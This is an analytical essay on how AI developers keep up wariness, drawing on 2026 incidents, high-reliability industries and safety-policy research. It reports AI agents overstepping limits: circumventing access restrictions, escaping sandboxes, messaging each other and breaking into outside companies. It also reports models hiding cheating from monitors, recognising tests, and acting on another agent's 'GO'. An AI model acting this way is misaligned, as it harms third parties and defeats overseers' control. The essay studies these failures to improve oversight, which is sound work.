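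This is a good argument against expecting AI to be fragile in the way rockets are. It is weaker against the security mindset, which focuses on failures that someone searches for. A model can survive random damage and still fail when a user looks for the right words, and Pope agrees that clever users quickly got past ChatGPT's safeguards.

Pope's main objection to using the security mindset in alignment is that training has no adversary. If a computer defence stops 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the other 1 per cent. But if an alignment technique gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, he thinks the problem is nearly solved, because the training process won't adapt to defeat the technique. A hostile AI would be an adversary, but it doesn't exist while its developers are deciding how to train it. Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible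 way to raise children.

Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on how many chances there are to fail. If developers used the technique on 50 powerful models, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending up with bad values, the chance of at least one bad model would be about 39 per cent. Pope could reply that 49 good models might be able to restrain one bad one. But the failures may not be independent, since a flaw in the technique could affect all 50.

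Defenders of the analogy accept that training isn't hostile. They reply that training searches an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well, and that developers have to choose the scoring before they know what the search will find. If it finds a program that works against them, they will have needed the security mindset before the search found it. Pope also wrote that ChatGPT wasn't trying to escape its own restrictions. Three years later, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests run by the agents' developers.

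The researcher who criticized the Arbital article thought it combined two separate claims. The first, which he found easy to defend, is that an AI may satisfy its goal in ways its developers didn't expect. The second, which he considered much more speculative, is that training may produce an AI with a different, perhaps even hostile, goal. The reply on Arbital cited evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Pope rejects this comparison because evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, while each person's brain learns its own tastes from scratch. People who grow up with ice cream and come to like it are learning from what they were given. He therefore thinks evolution tells us little about how a single trained model will behave in a new situation.

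He also thinks alignment researchers lack a kind of feedback that security researchers get. Someone who claims to have found a hole in a program can usually prove it by breaking in. In alignment, people disagree about what a demonstration shows. One programmer, for example, built a small mathematical model in which a self-reinforcing pattern took over the learning process. When Ulisse Mini later increased the model from 16 dimensions to 1,000, the results were very different and weakly suggested that larger systems have less of this problem. According to Pope, people disagreed about how to interpret even that result. But researchers who can't agree on when a method is broken will also find it hard to agree that it works, so the lack of clear feedback is as much a reason for caution as for optimism.

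### Arguments since 2025

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered that a book with that title ought to be full of evidence, but that this one relies on vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. They have a stake in the dispute, since they report that critics say their own work will destroy the world. They are right that an analogy can't establish how likely a disaster is, though the comparison with passwords can suggest what to examine in an AI system. Still, as with the nuclear plants Reason discussed, we can't demand a record of catastrophes before taking the risk of one seriously.

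*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that makes claims about safety, and aims to settle what evidence people should ask for. The code is modeled on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which require stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't want a figure like that for AI, because nobody has the accident data to support one, but he thinks researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. The code is meant to make researchers document their claims well enough for outsiders to check them, and it would not certify any system as safe.

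Navaie says that an AI system may hide its faults during a test, a problem high-reliability engineers mostly don't face, and that passing a test may therefore be evidence of deception. Passing is evidence of deception only if deceptive models pass more often than others do. Suppose that 90 per cent of models are safe, 5 per cent are openly faulty and 5 per cent are deceptive, and that these pass a test 99, 20 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. Among the models that pass, about 94 per cent are safe, 1 per cent are openly faulty and 5.3 per cent are deceptive. The test screens out most openly faulty models but barely changes the probability that a model is deceptive.

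Navaie checked ten alignment papers himself to see how researchers behave now, as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He concludes that independent checking can't be common, although with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. A more serious problem is that replications usually come out after the paper they test, so the original paper can't cite them. The full study will cover at least 30 papers and use a second reader, but it would also have to look for later tests of the same claims to measure independent checking properly.

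## How wary have AI developers been in practice?

The papers that Navaie checked show how researchers support their claims about safety, but not what the staff of an AI company do on a day when something looks slightly wrong. In 2026 the public learned more about such days, because OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of tests in which their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Both are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody can read unease off an incident report, but the answers to a few questions are a fair guide to it:

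- Did staff notice weak signals and tell someone who could act on them?
- How long did a problem last before anyone detected it?
- Did the company act before the problem harmed outsiders?
- Did it look for trouble while everything seemed to be going well?

The answer to the last question would tell us the most about chronic unease, but it is the hardest to get from outside, because companies rarely publish reports on months when little happened. Most of the accounts also come from the companies whose wariness is in question.

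### A pause over small faults

In one case OpenAI seems to have acted early. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it did things that the company's tests had not covered. In one experiment, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its access to the outside world and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

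OpenAI suspended access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

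This looks like preoccupation with failure. The leaked result did no obvious harm (other benchmark participants used the idea to set new records), and a less wary company might have been pleased with such a persistent model. But OpenAI does not give dates for the first misbehaviour or the pause, so we can't tell how quickly it reacted.

On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked another company. The reassuring report of several weeks without serious trouble covered only one model in one kind of use. OpenAI was also monitoring much of its training and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests where the attack began.

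### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Those tests measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left out many of the safeguards that it applies to its public products, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that came out with it on 26 August give the sequence of events:

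| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for other agents in a shared software store | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the messages, and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them |
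| 4–7 July | They overloaded the store and it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing yet |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Nothing yet |
| 19–21 July | They took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up a new alert, stopped the tests, made the connection with Hugging Face and announced it |

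The internal team saw the first signs about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the on-call staff received their alert 14 days before it. After the break-in began, OpenAI took nine days to realize that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe.

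OpenAI's staff therefore noticed the weak signals, and the problem was how they responded. OpenAI reports that the staff who answered the June alert had already worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They may have taken this as a sign that the test was working, since a test of hacking skill should produce behavior that looks like hacking. If so, they classified a surprise as something they already considered acceptable, as the shuttle engineers did with the first damaged O-ring.

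In July, the leaders who handled the store's failure did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. Like the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed, they fixed the immediate fault, and their repair wiped the board only by accident. By Reason's definition, OpenAI lacked an informed culture in the weeks that mattered, because the people deciding whether to resume the tests did not have current knowledge that others in the company had.

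The tests also had few layers of defence. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. There is good reason to leave these out when measuring the most a model can do. But doing so left OpenAI relying heavily on the sandbox to contain agents it had asked to find security flaws, and the sandbox depended on software with undiscovered flaws of its own. An uneasy manager would want extra monitoring in that setting, and OpenAI already had monitors it could have used, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour.

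### How obvious were the warnings at the time?

Warnings are easier to identify in hindsight. The staff on call in June did not know which of their alerts would matter, and they may have had many other alerts. OpenAI seems undecided about how harshly to judge the staff. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while its shorter public account says that they "should have".

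OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates the system's effectiveness somewhat, because the company improved the monitors during the investigation to better catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor is likely to do better on an incident that its makers have already studied.

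A fairer test uses only what the on-call staff knew on 27 June. They knew that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages and moving through its network. To justify stopping the tests, they didn't need to think an attack on another company was likely. Suppose that stopping to investigate would have cost $100,000, that an attack would have cost everyone involved a total of $50 million, and that stopping would have prevented half of such attacks. By the cost threshold for precautions, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 0.4 per cent.

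Whether the staff should have stopped the tests depends on how many similar alerts the company was getting and how the others turned out. To use invented figures, if one such alert in 100 led to an attack, they should have stopped, although they would have found nothing serious the other 99 times. If only one in 1,000 did, they were right to continue and were unlucky. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's engineers once did. People will keep obeying the rule only if false alerts are rare enough.

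The outside review that took place did not examine the June decision. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the sightings in May, the alert in June, the repair on 5 July and OpenAI's realization after 13 July. The review is useful evidence about how the agents behaved, but almost all the evidence about the staff's wariness still comes from OpenAI.

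### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day when it saw signs that models might have had internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had got into outside organizations' real systems. It told the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incident happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days.

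Mistakes in setting up the test environments had led the models to treat the real systems as part of a simulation. These mistakes were latent conditions, harmless until a model happened to reach a real system because of them.

Anthropic's speed in July counts both for and against it. Within two days of starting to look, it had found everything it later announced, so the evidence had been in its records all along and was not very difficult to find. A company that regularly made such searches in quiet periods would have found the April incident much sooner. But someone had to know what to search for. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident appeared in a single run, an employee who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them. Ordinary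 diligence would almost certainly have missed the incidents that Anthropic found quickly by searching for one sign, internet access.

So Anthropic learned from another company's accident, which many organizations fail to do. But like the airlines Madsen studied, it was learning about a kind of event that had already caused an accident. After 21 July, a test reaching the real internet was no longer just a danger people could imagine, because it had happened to a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also announced in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

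There were probably more weak signals to learn from. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

### Wariness or reaction?

After their tests went wrong, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused other work too. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all work with the research model mainly responsible for the attack. In August it paused some of the training of models it meant to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It says this came "at significant cost". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a computer-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions a temporary halt in training at Anthropic. In its own post of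 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower pause of several weeks in the training environments it thought were riskier.

These pauses are only weak evidence that the companies were wary. A wary company might give up time in a competitive industry to find out what had gone wrong, but a complacent one might also pause after such an embarrassment. Suppose that 95 per cent of wary companies and 80 per cent of complacent ones would suspend some work on learning that their agents had attacked another firm. A wary company would then be only about 1.2 times as likely as a complacent one to suspend work.

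A company's actions are better evidence when it could have got away with doing less. OpenAI announced its role in the attack only a day after discovering it. But Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigators had come across the network name of OpenAI's software store, so they might well have worked out who was responsible. Anthropic was under less pressure. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about those, but it told the organizations and then the public. This is good evidence of honesty about accidents, which Reason thought a safe organization needs, though it doesn't show that the company was uneasy in April.

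OpenAI paused training for two weeks and, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report. That may have been enough time to repair the known faults, but it was not long to look for unknown ones. Reason observed that conversions to the "safety faith" after an accident tend not to last. Whether the AI developers' conversions have lasted will be clearer after a year in which nothing has gone badly wrong.

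OpenAI's earlier pause of the long-running model is stronger evidence of wariness, because no outsider had complained and there had been little harm. The company seems to have been wary about a model its staff used every day and much less wary about agents running in a test environment.

### What the companies have promised

A promise made in advance could commit a company to stopping before harm occurs, when it has the most reason to carry on. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, five months before it announced the intrusions, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant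 lead over its competitors. According to Semafor's headline, the purpose was to avoid slowing development.

The new promise depends partly on what competitors are doing, whereas the old one depended only on the danger. There is a serious argument for this condition. If one company stops and equally capable rivals carry on, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from companies that may be less careful. But if the three leading companies are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so under such a policy none would have to stop, however worried they all were.

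Anthropic still suspended tests and training that summer under the new wording, and the old wording would not have guaranteed that it did. A company can act more or less cautiously than its documents suggest, which matters when interpreting the most thorough assessment of what AI companies have promised.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies. They based their 65 criteria, each with a checklist, on established practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its policy did not mention the practice and 100 per cent if it described the practice to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may"). One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria, another did it for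 those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, a single criterion that covers, roughly, whether a company tries to make awareness of risk part of its employees' daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, because its policy mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. xAI got 50 per cent, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments. Some companies scored better on two neighbouring criteria, which cover what leaders say about risk and whether staff can safely speak up. Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, both scored 90 per cent for protecting staff who raise concerns, though Stelling and colleagues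 disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped to write G42's policy.

No company scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, a less noticed result that is more closely related to chronic unease. The policies mostly list known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and set out what the company will do if a model becomes capable of them. Agents that OpenAI never meant to communicate set up a message board and pooled their work, behaviour that did not fit neatly into such a list.

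A company can score low without being complacent. Stelling and colleagues say they grade what the policies contain, not what people do, so a company with careful habits and a short policy would score badly. A company can also do less than its policy promises. xAI's policy promised to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Stelling and colleagues also assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February rewrite.

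The summer's events can't be used to check the scores either. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores, and both then had serious incidents. But they also had some of the most capable models, and they investigated the incidents and published what they found. As with the hospital units that Edmondson studied, the organizations that report the most errors don't necessarily make the most.

### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

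Months before the attack on Hugging Face, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had argued that the AI industry was normalizing deviance, as NASA had before the Challenger disaster. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes his essay with approval in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger worries that companies let the output of AI models trigger important actions, although models do not reliably follow instructions and an attacker can manipulate them by hiding commands in the text they read. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. They relax their guard or stop having people check the output because, in his words, "it worked last time". Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack did serious economic damage.

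The attack in July partly fits this pattern. OpenAI reports that one agent stopped because it had doubts about acting without permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated another model's untrusted output as permission. But companies can also relax human checks for good reasons. When Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with an automated check, it had evidence that the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Whether loosening a safeguard is drift or progress depends on whether the company did it because it had tested something better or because nothing had gone wrong so far.

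*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case about the companies that build the models, comparing them with the organizations behind three disasters. The first is Challenger. The second is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators had got used to dealing with small anomalies informally, so information about them never reached people who could have acted on it. The third is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had given a piece of flight software more control over the aircraft in steps that each seemed acceptable, while its own employees did much of the safety work on behalf of the regulator.

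From these cases and earlier research they take four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that there is danger.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, through the ordinary division of work and without anyone hiding it.
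- Erosion of independent oversight turns regulators into partners of the companies they regulate.

Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI development: companies race one another, treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate their safety teams from the people who decide on releases, and write and enforce their own rules. The researchers think more procedures will not be enough, because people can drift into unsafe practices while following every procedure.

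Barkett and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as a case of false assurance, but OpenAI's account fits structural secrecy better. One team saw the message board in May 2026, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who dealt with the failure in July still did not understand it. Nobody seems to have concealed anything. OpenAI also chose which week outsiders could investigate, which is a mild version of what happened between Boeing and its regulator.

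The comparison is weaker in other respects. Drift takes time and repetition. The shuttle engineers repeatedly accepted damaged O-rings over about five years, while at OpenAI only six or seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. OpenAI's staff did let the tests continue after several warnings, but there is no evidence that they did so because no harm had followed the earlier ones. They may have misjudged a new kind of problem. "Eroding oversight" is also a poor description of an industry that has never had a regulator like Boeing's.

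OpenAI had not given the agents permission to use the internet or to contact one another, so the people who saw them do both had a definite standard for judging the behaviour deviant. AI may have few settled standards of this kind, and Barkett and colleagues accept that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behaviour is often unclear.

The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. Barkett and colleagues picked three organizations that had disasters, which they acknowledge can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, but it reviewed research that applied the concept, so it was unlikely to find much else. They admit that AI companies talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same. This is plausible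 but, as they concede, hard to verify.

They describe how to tell drift from learning. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change when new information about safety arrives, and the thresholds should become more precise or stricter. Drifting companies should instead change their policies in response to competitors, making them more permissive and adding clauses that allow for competition. Anthropic's February change fits drift because it made pausing depend on the company's lead. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which followed an accident and made stopping easier, fits learning. Anthropic's openness about its change would not count against drift, since the shuttle engineers also wrote down their reasons.

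Two examples are too few to settle the question, and a larger study would face two difficulties. Leading companies release models so often that almost any change of policy will come within a few weeks of a competitor's release. A company can also loosen a rule because it has learned that a danger was smaller than it feared. Researchers would therefore need to judge each change without knowing its date, and ask whether the company gave new evidence for it. If companies gave such evidence for most of the loosening, and tightened their rules about as readily after minor incidents as after public ones, the comparison with NASA would look much weaker.

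Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying what former employees have said. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI in 2024, have publicly criticized the company. Kokotajlo did so because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Former employees know things that policy documents don't contain. But people who resign over safety are almost by definition more worried than their colleagues, and those who stay have salaries and shares that give them reason to feel reassured. Neither group can show how uneasy a typical employee is. An anonymous survey of current staff at several companies would be more informative. It could ask what they last reported as slightly wrong and what happened to the report.

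## How could AI developers sustain wariness?

A survey asking employees what they last reported as slightly wrong would be most useful if a company repeated it every few months, whether or not there had been an incident. Managers could then see the answers getting worse even if there had been no accidents. This is also why Reason wanted organizations to check their "vital signs." Other industries have used this and several other methods to keep people wary without a recent disaster, long enough to learn how each goes wrong.

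### Vital signs

Oil companies began to count more than injuries after the Texas City explosion. Under a 2010 American Petroleum Institute standard, they record events at four levels, from major leaks down to lapses such as overdue inspections. Lower-level events happen often enough for a manager to notice a change within months. No experiment has shown that counting them prevents explosions, because explosions are too rare to test this.

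An AI developer could track what share of its agents run without monitoring, how many exceptions to its isolation rules are in force, and how long reports of odd behaviour take to reach someone who can stop the work. The first figure would have shown a gap in monitoring at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, when the company was not monitoring the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools.

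OpenAI also measures monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability is a good vital sign because it can get worse while everything else looks fine. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' design so they can think longer before writing each piece of reasoning, which may leave monitors with less to read.

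A vital sign stops being informative when people try to improve the number instead of what it measures. If a company praises staff for closing alerts quickly, they can close them faster by investigating less carefully. Training an AI model can create the same problem. If an automated grader penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, and the monitors will seem to show an improvement. The training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 therefore recommend hiding the model's reasoning from such graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

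### Assigned dissent and red teams

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) want organizations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning pathologically critical thinkers. An older version of this idea is to appoint a devil's advocate. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and his colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business problem than groups that aimed for consensus. But the consensus groups were happier and more eager to keep working together, so a company might let the practice lapse.

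It also helps if critics believe their own objections. Experiments that Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001 compared people playing devil's advocate with people who really disagreed. Real disagreement led the rest of the group to more and better ideas, while devil's advocates tended to make the others think of new arguments for what they already believed.

AI developers should have no shortage of real disagreement. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees of frontier AI developers. Her post is quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

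Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which had been his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access she had already asked the company to remove.

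Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either. An employee deciding whether to report a worry has to allow that the researchers' version may be true. Reason's just culture requires people to know in advance what managers will punish, so the uncertainty does harm even if OpenAI behaved properly.

A red team goes further than a critic by attacking the system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should be isolated from. Such tests reveal little if the defenders know what is coming. In 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee did well against mock attackers, but investigators found that some guards had seen simulations of the attacks beforehand. AI models can similarly spoil a test if they recognize that they are being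 tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and setting a level at which work must stop.

### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams that feel good about a project they are about to start. The leader asks them to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. A person who would normally seem disloyal for doubting the plan can impress colleagues by thinking of a clever way it could fail.

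The idea goes back to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain past and future events, some presented as certain and others as only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. Klein later wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiment does not show this, because the researchers counted and classified the reasons without checking whether they were correct.

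In a 2010 study, Klein and two colleagues had students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. This would be good for an overconfident team, though lower confidence does not by itself improve a plan.

No AI developer seems to have announced that it holds premortems. They would suit the industry, because its safety policies contain so little about looking for unidentified kinds of risk. Before a test of agents' hacking skill, a manager could ask her team to imagine learning from the news that the agents had broken into another company. If OpenAI had done this in May 2026, someone who had seen the agents leaving each other messages might well have mentioned it.

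Premortems turn into ritual when the same people give the same answers each time, or when nobody has to act on the problems they list. A manager can delay this by inviting people from outside the project and by starting each premortem with what the team did about the problems from the last one.

### Planted test signals

At many airports, software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the image was fake. This practice, called threat image projection, gives screeners more to find, which should counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. It also lets managers measure how much screeners miss. By the rule of three, if screeners catch all of 60 planted weapons, they probably miss fewer than 5 per cent of weapons like those.

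Planting dangerous actions could also make alerts about AI agents more worth reading. For the detector that produced about 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones from 100,000 events, planting another 250 dangerous actions would raise the share of alerts that call for action from one in a hundred to about one in five. Reviewers would have a quarter more alerts to read.

Nobody knows how many real weapons get past airport screeners, so it is hard to say how much the fake ones help screeners catch them. Screeners can also learn to recognize the fake images if the collection is small. A more serious danger is that staff will assume a real attack is another test. They need to treat every signal as real until told otherwise, as people should with fire drills.

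OpenAI has done something close to this by replaying the July attack through its new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. But a replay checks the software, not the people who receive the alert, and people had let the tests go on in June.

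A real event in September is better evidence of how people respond to alerts. A model in training reached the internet through a badly configured service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began to investigate three minutes later. The response was impressive, but it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's staff had good reason to be nervous.

### Alert limits and shorter shifts

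Under European airport rules, screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then do something else for at least ten minutes. British air traffic controllers get a half-hour break after at most two hours. These limits fit laboratory findings on how quickly attention fades.

Organizations face pressure to relax such limits in quiet years, because longer shifts save money and seem to do no harm. A limit on the number of alerts can also fail, because engineers can meet it by switching off the most annoying alerts without asking whether they were useful.

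OpenAI uses a sequence of monitors to limit which findings reach its staff. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. The safety, security and research teams are paged only for the most serious findings.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a second monitor reviewed the 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones, and passed on 1 per cent of the false and 95 per cent of the real. People would then see about 20 alerts, roughly half of them real. The other 5 per cent of the real alerts would not reach them, because every monitor in a sequence has to catch the problem. The second monitor would also be much less useful if the same things fooled both monitors.

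OpenAI does not seem to have published a limit on how many alerts one person receives or how long anyone spends on call. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it covers. After a quiet year, a manager who needs that computing power for something else could easily propose checking a little less often, as with the pump seal.

### Stopping rules set in advance

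People find it easier to set conditions for stopping when they don't yet have a reason to carry on. Airlines, for instance, tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft's speed and rate of descent are not within set limits by a certain height. With this rule, a tired pilot does not have to weigh the risk of landing against an hour's delay.

Pilots mostly ignore the rule that they should abandon a landing approach that breaks the limits. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit group, found that they abandon only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Nearly all the others end in a safe landing, so the rule seems a little less necessary each time. Airlines that want pilots to follow it therefore have to look at the landings that went well.

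An automatic rule is harder to ignore than one that relies on staff to pause the work, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does. The company's September guidelines add that a training run should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The run would stop even if the on-call engineer were asleep, but she could still acknowledge the alert and do nothing.

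Companies have also set rules for whole models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" dangerous capability, and also during development for models that reach "Critical". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it reviewed set conditions for halting development if safeguards are not good enough.

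A company can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It could make this harder by publishing each change months before it takes effect, so nobody could loosen a rule in the same week the rule required a pause.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is harder to interpret. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, presented the decision as normal business, saying users would not have liked the model. If he is right, safety and commercial interests both favored cancellation, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when they conflict.

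### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion. An operator has to set out what could go wrong, what prevents it, and why that is enough. The burden is therefore on the operator to show that the system is safe, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

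People can also prepare a safety case without thinking carefully about whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger and was full of errors. The people who prepared it were supposed to examine whether the aircraft's clean record was deserved, but they assumed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the job as paperwork.

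OpenAI's proposal of 29 September 2026 would require a safety case before a developer starts reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. Their performance reviews would cover the safety case and how they handled any incident. The proposal does not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

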